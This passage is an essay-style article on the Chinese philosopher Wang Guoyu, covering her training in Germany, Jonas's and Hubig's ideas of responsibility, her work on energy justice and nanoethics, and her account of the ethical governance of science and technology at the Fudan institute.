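# Wang Guoyu's ethics of technology and leadership of the Fudan institute

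## Wang's career and the German idea of responsibility

Wang Guoyu (王国豫) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. She works on the ethics of technology, the branch of applied ethics concerned with which technologies people should develop and use, how they should do so, and who is responsible for the results. She has written about nanotechnology, genetics, energy and artificial intelligence. Since November 2022 she has also directed the CAST–FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future (the Fudan institute), which the university runs with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). Her work is easier to understand in light of a debate in Germany, where she did part of her training. Philosophers there have argued since the 1970s over what responsibility can mean when a technology has effects that nobody intended.

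### From Fudan to Germany and back

Wang received her first degree, in philosophy, from Fudan University in July 1984 and stayed on as a teaching assistant until September 1989. Her official Fudan biography, *Guoyu Wang* (2026), lists her next post as beginning in January 1996 at Dalian University of Foreign Languages, in north-eastern China, where she lectured and directed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries. In November 1997 she received a master's degree in philosophy and German language and literature from the Freie Universität Berlin.

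In August 2002 she moved to Dalian University of Technology as an associate professor. She spent some months in Magdeburg on exchange grants in 2000 and again in 2003, and from August 2005 to August 2008 she was a visiting professor of philosophy at the University of Stuttgart. During that stay, in July 2007, she received her doctorate from Dalian University of Technology, with joint training at Stuttgart. Dalian made her a full professor that December.

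Fudan appointed her professor of philosophy in March 2016, more than 26 years after she had left the university. Fudan lists her Dalian post until December 2017, so she held both posts for about 21 months. She continued to publish with Dalian colleagues afterwards.

Wang researched Germany as well as studying there. *Wang Guoyu*, a second staff profile from Fudan University, lists her 2009–2012 project on the theoretical foundations and social mechanisms of German technology ethics, funded by China's National Social Science Fund. Her book *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany* followed in October 2018. The word "mechanism" in both titles suggests that she wanted to show Chinese readers how German institutions applied ethics, as well as what German philosophers taught.

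In *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, Liu divides the history of Chinese philosophy of technology since 1949 into five stages. One consisted largely of translating foreign theory. In the latest, Chinese philosophers are trying to build a philosophy of technology of their own. Wang has done both kinds of work, and the energy argument at the end of this section is of the second kind.

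### Jonas and responsibility for the future

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (The Principle of Responsibility) in 1979. He argued that earlier ethics dealt with how people living near each other in space and time treated one another, because human beings lacked the means to do lasting damage to nature. In his view, modern technology gave them those means, and its effects accumulate, spread over the whole earth and reach people who do not yet exist.

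Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the continued existence of genuine human life on earth. Theis (2019) explains in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that this depends on separating two senses of responsibility. In the legal sense, people answer for deeds they have already committed, or at least begun. In the moral sense that interested Jonas, they are responsible for what still has to be done, because something vulnerable is in their power. Philosophers call this second sense forward-looking responsibility.

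Jonas's model of responsibility was a parent's duty to a newborn child. The parent has signed no agreement and can expect nothing in return, yet the duty covers the whole of the child's life and allows no breaks. He thought a statesman has the same kind of duty towards a community, except that the statesman has sought the office. For decisions under uncertainty, he added a rule he called the heuristics of fear, which is to think through in detail what could go wrong and give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

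Jonas admitted that it was hard to say why anyone should owe anything to people who do not exist, and that the question perhaps had no answer outside religion. His own answer was metaphysical. He argued that living things pursue ends, and that reaching an end is good and failing to reach it is bad, so nature contains values whether or not anyone is there to judge. The capacity to have ends is better than its absence, which makes it good in itself, and any free being with the power to protect it therefore has a duty to do so.

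Critics usually object that such reasoning draws an "ought" from an "is". Jonas replied by returning to the newborn, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges everyone nearby to look after it. Theis finds the argument unclear at the decisive step, where having ends becomes a good in itself, and points to a footnote in which Jonas conceded that he was partly relying on his readers' spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. The criticism is fair, but it weakens Jonas's justification for the duty more than the duty itself, since a reader can reject purposes in nature and still think it wrong to leave later generations a ruined planet.

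Jonas's problem with agency is harder to solve. He saw that a single citizen can do almost nothing about the future of mankind, whereas a parent can look after a child, so he turned to politics and called for a policy of renunciation. His advice to statesmen was very general, and Theis calls some of it trivial.

### Hubig and the responsibility of institutions

Christoph Hubig, a German philosopher of technology, then took up the problem. *Veröffentlichungen* (Hubig 2024), his complete list of publications, includes work on the ethics of institutions from as early as 1979 and a 2005 report from the philosophy institute at Stuttgart, where Wang arrived that August. The short 1991 essay *Verantwortung für die Technik* contains the core of his argument.

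It begins with three ways of dealing with technical things. Someone who uses a hammer chooses the purpose, controls the tool and can correct a bad stroke. Someone who operates a machine still chooses the purpose but only starts a process that others have fixed in advance. Nobody uses or operates a transport network or an energy supply in these senses. Such systems determine which actions are open to people. The people who design, build and apply them are so far apart that their efforts no longer add up to one action under anyone's control, and the combined effects include results that no one wanted or can trace to a particular act.

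Some writers conclude that engineers bear no responsibility at all. Hubig reports that they compare the engineer to a man trying to drive a nail into a wall during an earthquake, who cannot tell whether he misses through his own clumsiness or because the wall is moving. Hubig rejects this conclusion. He also rejects the opposite view, that each engineer must become a "moral hero", because an engineer who walks out can be replaced, and in the well-known scandals a lone warning changed nothing. Nor does he think it enough for engineers to feel responsible while their firms carry the legal liability. A firm that can estimate what a death will cost it may find compensation cheaper than a safer design, as in the case of the Ford Pinto, and liability then gives it a reason to leave the danger in place.

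So responsibility has to lie with collective subjects. In Hubig's vocabulary an institution shapes the ends that people pursue, by rewarding some and punishing others, and an organisation supplies the means. Because both govern what individuals are able to do, both should answer for the *possible* consequences, and he grades the duty by how much anyone can know:

- Where the risks are limited and calculable, the people affected must be able to weigh them and must have a real alternative. A majority vote can settle the matter so long as a later majority can reverse it.
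- Where only simulations are available, the burden of proof shifts. If recognised simulations cannot rule out a certain harm, society should hold back the technology from wide use until scientists agree.
- Where the survival of mankind or of nature is at stake, no majority has the authority to impose the risk, and anyone with well-founded suspicions may refuse loyalty to those who do.

This is forward-looking responsibility assigned to a specific party. Hubig's second rule also serves part of the purpose of Jonas's heuristics of fear, but it is narrower because a recognised simulation has to support the fear.

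Hubig gives three reasons against splitting an institution's responsibility among its members. The resulting shares would be as opaque as the system itself. Somebody would have to assign them, somebody else would have to authorise that person, and so on without end. And harms that arise only from the combination of many acts cannot be divided into portions. Instead, he favours having people who represent an institution and answer for it politically whatever they did themselves, public hearings in which the real decision-makers must appear, and a technology court modelled on competition courts. He rejects a central office for steering technology because it would be too slow. It would reduce the risks of new inventions but create other risks by delaying them.

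### Wang's own position

These ideas are Jonas's and Hubig's, and attributing them to Wang would require evidence. Wang does, however, have close ties to Hubig. They published a joint paper on technology assessment and value conflict in 2005, and Wang now sits on the advisory board of the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a German yearbook that Hubig co-edited for many years.

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions about it. Grunwald and Frigo (2026), in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?*, treat it as a practice with its own concepts, methods and institutions. Armin Grunwald heads one such institution in Karlsruhe. Studying effects cannot settle every decision, because a technology often serves one value at the expense of another. Hubig gives the example of a country that wants to close down a dangerous source of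 power but may have to rely on another whose long-term burdens nobody can yet assess. He writes that in such a case, talk of weighing goods against each other is a stopgap and never a justification.

Wang gives her view of how to assess a project in *Feasibility and Acceptability in Engineering*, a 2018 chapter written with Xu Cao and Lei Li. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, most feasibility studies consider technology, cost and materials but ignore whether the public finds the project acceptable. This neglect provokes resistance, makes governments, companies and engineers lose credibility, and forces some projects to stop or move elsewhere.

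That is a sound practical argument, but the moral argument still has to be made. A technology has acceptance if people in fact put up with it, and acceptability if they have good reason to. Hubig devoted an essay to the tension between the two in 1996. A badly informed public may accept a dangerous plant, and a well-informed public may fight a harmless one because officials have lied before. Protest shows that acceptance is missing, but it takes a further argument to show that the protesters are right, or that they had a claim to be heard even if they were wrong.

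In 2021 Wang replied to Carl Mitcham, an American philosopher of technology, in "'Big Issues' and 'Small Issues' in the Philosophy of Technology", published in the Chinese journal *Philosophical Trends*. Hubig had cited Mitcham thirty years earlier on the problem of untraceable consequences. Wang's own writing ranges from the siting of a single plant to the future of mankind. She and Mitcham continued to work together after the exchange, and Fudan University lists a volume on AI ethics, in press in 2026, that they are editing with Alfred Nordmann.

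### A worked example: energy justice

Wang's most explicit argument about responsibility concerns energy. Jianing Guan, Lei Li and Wang made it in a chapter of *Energy Justice Across Borders* (Bombaerts, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020), which Wang co-edited. Energy justice is the study of who gets energy, who bears the harm of producing it and who decides.

In earlier research, some scholars ask whether everyone has access to energy and a fair share of its benefits. Others ask whether the people affected can take part in decisions, and still others ask who should be responsible for the damage. Guan, Li and Wang's first premise in the chapter is that most of this work rests on the freedom, equality and responsibility of individuals.

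Their next premise is that energy raises conflicts this vocabulary does not capture. Each household's energy use may be reasonable while the total pollutes the air for everyone, and later generations cannot use the fuel that the present one burns. They conclude that a theory of energy justice must start from the relations between its subjects, individual and collective. They find a model in the "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase that China's president, Xi Jinping, has made a theme of foreign policy. To develop this idea, they draw on Aristotle, Hegel and Marx, and on the Confucian idea of *yi*, which they explain as what is fitting in a relationship. They cite neither Jonas nor Hubig, although their discussion of collective subjects is close to Hubig's.

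Their main case is Yulin, a coal, oil and gas region in northern Shaanxi province. Mining and drilling there have destroyed 17,300 hectares of vegetation, and wind erosion has degraded another 20,000 hectares of land. China's richer east uses much of the energy without paying for the damage. State-owned companies keep most of the proceeds, the central government takes taxes and a share of the profit, and local people have received too little compensation. The authors want a system of ecological compensation and a stronger sense of community between the regions.

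The argument's first premise is too strong, since the chapter itself credits Kirsten Jenkins and others with extending responsibility to companies, governments and non-governmental organisations. The conclusion is also less of a break with individualism than it sounds, because Guan, Li and Wang still treat every human being as the "ultimate unit of concern". They do change who owes something to individuals, and here they have a point, since no individual in Shanghai can repair the soil of Yulin. But their complaint about Yulin is largely about unfair shares between regions, and a theorist of distribution could make it without appealing to a shared future.

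The most serious objection is that if everyone shares a responsibility, nobody may be answerable for it. If mankind as a whole must look after the climate, each member can blame the others. The chapter is open to this objection because it faults the developed east of China for compensating the resource-rich west too little, but does not say which body in the east should pay, how much, or what happens if that body refuses. It defines the debtor for carbon emissions just as broadly, as the developed countries, which grew rich on past emissions and now stand to gain again from low-carbon technology. But it also advises each country to follow an energy path suited to its own resources, and for China, which consumed 23.2 per cent of the world's energy in 2017, that means relying mainly on coal for a long time. A large emitter could therefore accept everything the chapter says about the common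 destiny of mankind without changing what it does.

Hubig's essay offers an answer to the objection, though Guan, Li and Wang do not use it. Collective responsibility becomes definite when it belongs to a particular institution whose representatives outsiders can question and remove, and whose actions a court can stop. A state-owned oil company and a provincial government have such representatives, but mankind does not. However, this remedy requires outsiders with real power over the institution, and the chapter gives the coordinating role to the national government, which also takes a share of Yulin's profits.

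Litigation in Chinese courts provides some evidence that the two ideas are compatible. *Civil society environmental litigation and Confucian energy justice* studies Friends of Nature, an environmental organisation that has brought lawsuits over energy projects. It interprets the suits as an expression of Confucian justice, which puts the collective interest and the conservation of resources for future generations ahead of fair treatment of individuals. Since a lawsuit has a named defendant, if this interpretation is right, people can have a view of justice much like Wang's and still hold a particular company responsible for what it has done, provided that the law lets somebody sue.

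## Nanotechnology: how to judge a technology before its effects are known

At Dalian University of Technology, Wang used nanotechnology to study what responsibilities people have when a technology is so new that nobody knows what damage it might do. Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Familiar materials can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but also makes their effects on lungs or rivers hard to foresee.

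Eric Drexler, an American futurist, warned in 1986 that nanoscale machines able to copy themselves could threaten all life on earth, and in 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in a widely read essay. In 2003 the ETC Group, an environmental organisation, called for a worldwide pause in nanotechnology research. Some supporters of the technology then demanded more work on its ethics, because they feared such a pause otherwise. Wang, Gong and Zhang (2011), in *纳米伦理* (Nanoethics), reviewed the resulting debate for Chinese scientists. They cite a finding that the United States set aside 16 to 28 million dollars for research on nanotechnology's social effects in 2001 and spent less than half of it.

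### Three uncertainties

An ordinary machine's behavior is uncertain because outside disturbances may change it. Wang and colleagues think the uncertainty of nanotechnology is more fundamental, and they begin with how it is defined. UNESCO has counted dozens of definitions. Some give only a size, some describe hoped-for results such as cheaper materials, and some list current research topics. Size alone excludes very little because almost any kind of matter could qualify, as Ferrari (2010) observes in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*. Physicists, chemists and biologists therefore study nanotechnology by different methods, and nobody has a complete picture of it.

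No one knows what people will use nanotechnology for, either. It is an enabling technology, meaning that it serves many possible ends and has no fixed final use. The same is true of general models, which are large AI systems adaptable to many tasks. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) later examined the ethics of these models in *通用模型的伦理与治理*. Unlike someone assessing a dam, whose purpose is known, someone assessing an enabling technology has to guess its uses before guessing the effects of each use. There are even more uses to guess when engineers combine the technology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science.

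The last uncertainty is how nanotechnology will affect society. Wang and her co-authors expect it to change how people produce things, how they live and perhaps how they think. Some products were already on sale in 2011, but a real age of nanotechnology was still far off, so most judgements about its social effects were based on imagination.

The problem of definition matters least of the three. A toxicologist can test a given particle without defining nanotechnology, although a legislator who wants to regulate "nanomaterials" must define the term.

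Some philosophers doubt the need for nanoethics, the study of the ethical questions that nanotechnology raises. Ferrari reports Fritz Allhoff's argument that none of these questions differs in any relevant way from those about other technologies. To judge whether any technology, including nanotechnology, distributes benefits unfairly, one needs an account of fair distribution and then has to check whether the technology violates it. Wang and colleagues accept that ethicists had already discussed privacy, justice and the relation between people and machines, and they call the claim that nanoethics is an independent discipline somewhat exaggerated. But they reply that nanoethics has to deal with a world that is still only possible, while other branches of applied ethics deal with existing technologies and actual conduct.

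The reply shows that nanoethics needs different methods, but not that it needs new moral principles. The need for different methods is not unique to nanotechnology, because ethicists were in much the same position with early genetic engineering. This weakens the case for a separate discipline, but also means that the argument from uncertainty applies to other young technologies.

### The argument for judging early

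Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Present knowledge cannot predict what nanotechnology will do. Neither logic nor experience can settle the matter, and even simulated scenarios start from today's knowledge and norms.
2. If people wait until the technology is mature, the harm may be irreversible.
3. Judging a mere vision of the technology carries a moral risk of its own.
4. Doing nothing evades a responsibility that people already have.
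5. Ethicists should therefore help to shape the technology while it develops, by assessing the directions it might take and the conditions for each.

The third step cites the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, but the review does not explain what the moral risk is. One possible example is that an early condemnation could deprive patients of a treatment that would have proved safe. Another is that approving something dangerous too early could make it seem respectable.

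The first two steps closely resemble the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change it but does not know what to change. The American legal scholar Lin (2011) quotes Collingridge's warning that once the unwanted consequences have become apparent, the technology "is no longer easily controlled". Wang, Gong and Zhang never mention Collingridge. His dilemma concerns what a society can know and control, but they also ask what it is entitled to do on poor evidence and whether it may excuse itself from acting.

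Their fourth step depends on forward-looking responsibility, so anyone who thinks people answer only for past deeds will see no responsibility to evade. The first step is too strong as stated. If nobody could predict anything, nobody would have a reason to prefer one direction of research to another, and shaping the technology would be no better informed than ignoring it.

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) show how a weaker premise could support the same conclusion. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. Guston and Sarewitz recommend small, informed steps, with constant monitoring and correction. The comparison is limited because people have seen many hurricanes and agree that they are bad, whereas they may have no such experience with a new technology and may disagree about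 which outcomes are bad. Still, partial knowledge is enough to justify precautions against some harms.

The argument also has a gap before its conclusion. The ETC Group could accept the first four steps and still conclude that research should stop. To reach their own conclusion, Wang and her co-authors need a further premise, that the likely benefits make continuing with care better than pausing. They plainly believe this, and insist that ethical reflection is not opposition to nanotechnology, but they offer no separate argument against a pause.

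### Speculation about things that may never exist

In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007), Adam Keiper, the editor of an American journal, thought nanoethics premature. He contrasted it with bioethics, which began by applying old methods of ethics to medicine, a practice that had existed for thousands of years. The word "nanotechnology" covered two very different things. Hundreds of companies and universities were developing new materials, already present in cosmetics and stain-resistant clothing. A tiny group was modelling machines that would build objects atom by atom but might never exist. The American government was spending about 1.4 billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, but none of it on these machines. Wang and her co-authors describe Keiper's position as neutral, although the essay is openly sceptical.

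Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt who is now one of Wang's co-editors, made the objection more precise. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises arguments that start from a remote possibility and then treat it as certain. One such argument is that if engineers could link brains to machines, then we must decide now how to protect the privacy of thought. Another of his examples comes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits four years later, and the draft minutes included a calculation that at this rate they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that such reasoning confuses what the laws of nature permit with what anyone can build. It also uses up scarce ethical attention on imaginary devices while real ones go unexamined, such as the brain-stimulating electrodes that were already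 changing patients' moods.

The 2011 review contains passages of this kind. James Moor and John Weckert, the philosophers who introduced the term "nanoethics", had suggested that nanoscale devices might fairly easily detect states such as anger or sexual arousal, a suggestion Nordmann had singled out. Wang and colleagues repeat it with approval, then imagine engineers scanning a whole brain into a supercomputer, and ask how much private space people would have left. They also write that since nanotechnology belongs to the future, all the possibilities may become real. That does not follow, because some of them may be technically impossible.

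They do not answer Nordmann by name, but they do reply to the general charge. They argue that uncertainty makes ethical reflection more necessary, because risky activities affect people's lives and property, and an ethical framework has to show the limits of action where knowledge cannot. This is a good answer for particles that factories already make, but applied to mind-reading machines it would justify too much, because one could say the same of any imaginable danger.

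Nordmann offers a better way to choose. He argues that ethicists should ask why people now should accept a particular promise about the future, how credible the promise is, and whether it would solve a problem they acknowledge, rather than what the future will bring. A vision deserves scrutiny when it guides currently funded research. This approach is compatible with the review, which cites Armin Grunwald's view that ethicists can sometimes judge the purpose or the means of a technology without predicting its consequences. For example, a project to read people's thoughts without their consent would be wrong in its purpose even if it failed.

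However, being as strict as Nordmann can mean neglecting important subjects. His essay also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. The inference was weak, as Nordmann said, but the subject was worth early thought, and governments now treat it as urgent.

### Workers exposed to nanoparticles

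Both critics accept that the safety of nanoparticles is already a real question. Workers are likely to be exposed first, because particles small enough to enter the body can escape during research, production, storage, transport and disposal. Wang and colleagues treat safety as more than a technical matter. They follow John Stuart Mill in regarding security as something society owes equally to everyone and as the minimum requirement of justice.

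When a factory makes a new particle whose toxicity researchers have only begun to study, precaution requires the employer to introduce workable protection before anyone has proved harm. That means choosing the work site and controlling exposure with the danger in mind, and providing medical care. The requirement covers everyone who makes, transports or disposes of the particle.

Disclosure requires scientists to promptly tell the public, and above all the workers, what they learn about toxicity. An honest report must also include what nobody has tested. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanomaterials research centre at Rice University, said in 2002 that her team had found no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials, as Keiper recounts in The New Atlantis. The review also cites Robert McGinn's view that scientists must warn people at risk even when the scientists did not cause the danger and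 cannot prevent it. McGinn adds a duty to serve the employer's legitimate interests, but these can hardly include hiding a hazard from the staff.

The law can discourage companies from being open about their products. Keiper describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver ions. American regulators proposed to treat the machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised that the ions killed bacteria. The company could have escaped regulation by dropping the claim, without changing the machine. A duty of disclosure therefore has to depend on what a product contains or does, not on what its maker advertises.

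Choice is the most demanding of the three requirements. Wang and her co-authors say that workers have a right to choose whether to run the risk, and under Hubig's condition, people affected by a risk must have a real alternative. Even an informed worker has very little choice if the only alternative to exposure is losing the job. The employer would have to offer other work, or someone would have to support those who refuse. Wang and her co-authors do not say in the review who should pay for this.

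### Three methods and a plan for real-time assessment

The review describes three ways of assessing nanotechnology while it is still developing. Prospective assessment uses a material's known properties to work out what it might do. It has been most useful for the health and environmental risks of particles, which is further evidence that present knowledge can predict some effects.

Process-tracking assessment compares a particular application with the product it would replace. Researchers at Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe compared a nanotechnological coating with water-based, solvent-based and powder coatings, and carbon nanotube catalysts with iron oxide catalysts. This method produces definite results about ecological effects, but it works only once an application exists.

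Constructive assessment rests on the idea that many people build a technology together, from basic research to disposal. Assessors examine each stage separately, identify who is responsible at that stage and devise precautions for it. Michael Steinfeldt, whom Wang and her co-authors cite, argues that the scope for prevention is greatest during research and shrinks as the technology takes shape. This method responds most directly to Collingridge's problem, because assessors try to learn about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change.

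Under this heading the review places the real-time technology assessment of Guston and Sarewitz, who wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratories from the outset. Their plan has four parts, which are meant to run at the same time:

- Researchers study earlier technologies to see who responded to them and how. The public reacted differently to genetically modified organisms in medicine and in agriculture, for instance, which may help to anticipate reactions to artificial cells.
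- They map current research, to find out which laboratories are doing what and where the gaps are.
- They follow media coverage and public attitudes, including fear, so that conflicts come to light early.
- They combine expert forecasts with discussions between scientists and lay people, and then check whether the discussions changed the research.

One of Guston and Sarewitz's examples is a porous crystal that could float in polluted air and trap the pollutants. People might welcome cleaner air but worry about breathing in the crystals. If scientists heard this while still designing the material, they could change the design or pursue another use. Guston and Sarewitz treat the idea that such discussions will lead researchers to make better choices as a hypothesis to test. They also admit that nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment, and propose pilot projects.

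Wang and colleagues, who knew the plan through a later article by Mette Ebbesen, describe it as concerned less with the dangers of a technology than with whether the public finds the results acceptable. This description is too narrow, since the plan was also meant to reduce harmful effects and change what laboratories do. The difference matters because a company could study public attitudes merely to learn how to sell an unchanged product.

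### Why the public should take part

The review gives reasons for involving the public in decisions about nanotechnology. Taxpayers fund most of the basic research, so they are entitled to know where that research is going and to take part in making policy. A few people usually collect the profits of a new technology, while many others bear its risks to health and the environment. The technology may also fail without public trust, as European and American experience had shown. Most people in China were still optimistic about science, but resistance to large-scale planting of genetically modified rice suggested that they increasingly wanted information and a choice.

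These reasons support different kinds of participation. Participation meant to secure trust fails if the public says no, but if people have a right to take part because they pay for the research and bear its risks, their refusal must carry some weight in the decision. Wang and her co-authors give both kinds of reason but don't say whether the public may stop a project. They also want the public to share responsibility for the future, which would be unfair if the public had no power over the decision.

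One difficulty is that few people understand nanotechnology. In a 2010 survey cited by Dalton-Brown (2013) in *Towards a Global Ethics*, only 45 per cent of Europeans said they had heard of it. The review therefore calls on scientists to explain the benefits and dangers openly. It also proposes scholars in the humanities and social sciences as mediators, and calls them trained representatives of the public interest. That description needs more support, since the public did not choose these scholars. Keiper had already mocked social scientists for writing at length about their own importance to nanotechnology.

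Timing is also a problem. Guston and Sarewitz note that public concern usually grows only after a product reaches the market, when the best opportunity to change it has passed. China also started from a narrower debate. Dalton-Brown found that toxicity was the main worry in both China and the European Union, but that they differed in how they applied precaution and how widely the public discussed the issues.

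### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation means bringing foresight, public values and affected people into research and development from the start. The Institute for the History of Natural Sciences' call for papers on the Chinese view of the subject, *STS中心在Jounral of Responsible Innovation组织专栏* (2024), quotes Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, who describe a move from governing risk to governing innovation itself. On this view, people should ask what a new technology is for as well as whether it is safe.

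Much of this is already in the 2011 review, which uses the term "responsible development" and ends with the question of who decides which possibilities should become real. The likeness is not surprising, since Yang and Tang (2023), in *负责任研究与创新的国际研究*, analysed 657 international publications on responsible innovation and identified technology assessment as one of its foundations. But Wang does not appear to have published a sustained treatment of responsible innovation under that name, and the resemblance is not enough to credit her with a theory of it. Her 2016 paper with Ma Shiwen covers converging technologies, the combination of nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science that the review had identified as especially hard to predict.

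A scheme that Mei and Sun (2025) apply to human genetic enhancement in *从责任伦理反思人类基因增强的伦理治理* shows most clearly what the approach adds. It has four elements: anticipation, reflection, deliberation and feedback. The review deals at length with the first three. Feedback requires more, because the results of the other three have to reach the people who run the research and change what they do. Those people work in laboratories, so for *负责任创新何以可能？* Xu and Wang Nan (2021) did fieldwork in a self-driving car laboratory at Tsinghua University to learn how its researchers understood and practised responsible innovation. For the factory with the untested particle, feedback would mean deciding in advance which toxicity results would halt production and who had the authority to halt it.

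## What ethical governance means, and how the Fudan institute practises it

Ethical governance of science and technology, officially *keji lunli zhili* (科技伦理治理) in China, means steering research and its uses by ethical norms, reviews and institutions. For example, somebody needs the power to hold a factory to its promise to halt production after a bad toxicity result. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued national opinions on the subject in March 2022. *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "ethics first" as the first requirement. Officials are to concentrate on prevention and bring ethics into every stage of research and development to achieve responsible innovation. The Fudan institute opened eight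 months after the opinions were issued, and within three weeks Wang submitted a paper on what ethical governance means.

### Three readings of one term

The Chinese term sets the words for science and technology, ethics, and governance side by side, and the grammar leaves open how they relate. Wang (2023), in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, separates three levels:

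- **Governing violations.** Breaches of ethics at the frontier of research are the object of governance.
- **Governing by norms.** Ethics is the instrument of governance, and its norms bind and restrict what scientists and engineers do.
- **Justifiable governance.** The governing must itself be ethical. Its process and its purpose have to be responsible, serve human well-being and stand up to moral argument.

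Wang's word for a level, *jingjie*, usually means a stage of attainment, so the title suggests that each level is higher than the last. But a government can punish breaches and enforce norms very efficiently even when the norms are unjust. Only the demand for justification applies to the people who write and enforce the rules. It is also the vaguest of Wang's demands, because what serves human well-being overall may be hard to justify to the particular people it harms.

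### A hospital that shares genomic data

Suppose a hospital in Shanghai wants to share the genomes of ten thousand patients with a university and a drug company. If an employee secretly sells a copy, the hospital must find the culprit, punish the sale and limit the damage. This kind of governance applies only when someone breaks a rule.

Norms, such as those in China's rules on ethics review, apply before anything goes wrong. The country's trial measures on ethics review, which CSET has also translated, cover research with human participants, including surveys and observational studies. The National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) add rules for medicine. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, credits the 2023 rules with specifying what informed consent must include and requiring institutions to fund their ethics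 committees properly. It also notes that the rules do not directly address privately funded research and that they allow exemptions from review for research with publicly available data.

Even if the hospital collected every signature, removed every name and obtained its committee's approval, it could still struggle to justify what it did. Chen and Wang (2022), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Genomics in China*, reviewed 89 Chinese-language studies. In one, a survey of 1,647 households in Hangzhou, 78.2 per cent of respondents had never heard of genetic testing or knew only the term. Patients who know this little can sign a valid form without understanding what they have agreed to. Their brothers and children, who share much of the same DNA, have not signed a form. The drug company may also develop a treatment that the patients cannot afford.

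An act can also break a norm and still be justifiable. For example, a doctor who sends a newborn's genetic sequence to a foreign specialist before the committee can meet may be able to defend the act to everyone it affects.

A real dispute in 2023 followed a similar pattern. Fudan and 25 other institutions published the first pangenome reference for the Chinese population, a map built from many people's genomes to show variation that a single genome would miss. Su (2023) reports in *中国人泛基因组图谱上Nature引争议* (A Chinese pangenome in Nature causes controversy) that the researchers said the state authority for human genetic resources had approved the release. Critics online still accused them of exposing China's secrets. One widely shared post compared the project to paying to have one's own kidney cut out and given away.

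Official approval established that the release complied with the rules, but neither the approval nor the anger settles whether it was right. Unlike a kidney donor, who loses the kidney, the researchers still have their data, and several scientists told Su they worried about too little sharing. Justifying the release would require weighing the benefit to future patients against privacy and the memory of foreign exploitation, which Su mentions as one source of the fear. Wang's criteria cover all of these considerations but do not specify who should weigh them.

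### Shared responsibility, in medicine and online

Wang had worked on patient data before, as chief scientist of a national research programme on the ethics and regulation of precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. The programme funded *Construction of Precision Medicine Ethics* (Tao and Wang, 2020). Tao Yingshi and Wang start from the links between one person's health and everyone's, and propose a "community with a shared future for human health", a variation on the phrase that Wang and her co-authors applied to energy. Their three principles are to protect privacy, to build and share databases together, and to share responsibility and governance.

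Privacy and sharing conflict in the hospital's case, since removing enough detail to hide the patients' identities makes the data less useful, and nothing in the principles determines which should take priority. Shared responsibility, which Wang discussed again in a 2023 paper on precision medicine, raises the same problem as it did over Yulin, because patients, doctors, companies and the state may each wait for the others to act. Tao and Wang's practical proposals are more convincing. They want ethical rules, training, stronger review and better legislation, and a review committee is at least a specific body that outsiders can hold to account.

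In *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China* (2024), a comment in Nature Human Behaviour, Wang explains how research ethics developed in China and why she thinks review by such committees promotes responsible innovation. She leads and serves on ethics committees, so she knows how they work but also has a stake in the conclusion. Independent support for her thesis would require figures on how many projects committees alter or stop, and on whether harm falls as a result. Committees also cannot improve private projects they never review.

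Wang's concern with digital data goes beyond medicine. In 2021 she and the computer scientist Mei Hong argued that digitalisation is creating a world parallel to the physical one. This digital world extends what people can know and raises productivity, but the people and things in it are virtual and "out of domain" (roughly, detached from their local settings). Wang and Mei review three existing responses to the resulting ethical problems. Some writers criticise "dataism", the belief that data can capture everything that matters. Others build ethics into algorithms and devices, so that the hospital's software, for instance, would not export a genome without a record of consent. Still others promote responsible innovation through law and policy.

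They themselves propose shaping an ethical order for the digital world by making people better able to take part in it and govern it. They recommend that China put as much effort into the public's digital abilities as into digital infrastructure. The advice is sensible, since people who cannot follow a decision can hardly contest it. But even a patient who understands databases perfectly needs a legal right to find out who opens the files on a hospital's server.

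### An objection from Tsinghua

Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubts that research on science and technology ethics has a clear subject or much practical use. *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* (Wang Shuo, 2026) counts 7,103 articles in leading Chinese journals by 2024. About 60 per cent of them had appeared since 2019, after the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by editing the genes of babies. Wang Shuo complains that researchers use one term for the professional integrity of scientists, the risks of particular technologies and the moral order of a whole society. He also complains that they write about principles while practice makes no progress. Institutions around the world issued more than 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations on AI ethics between 2016 and 2022, but few concrete measures followed. He wants more surveys, case studies,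 analysis of social media and simulations.

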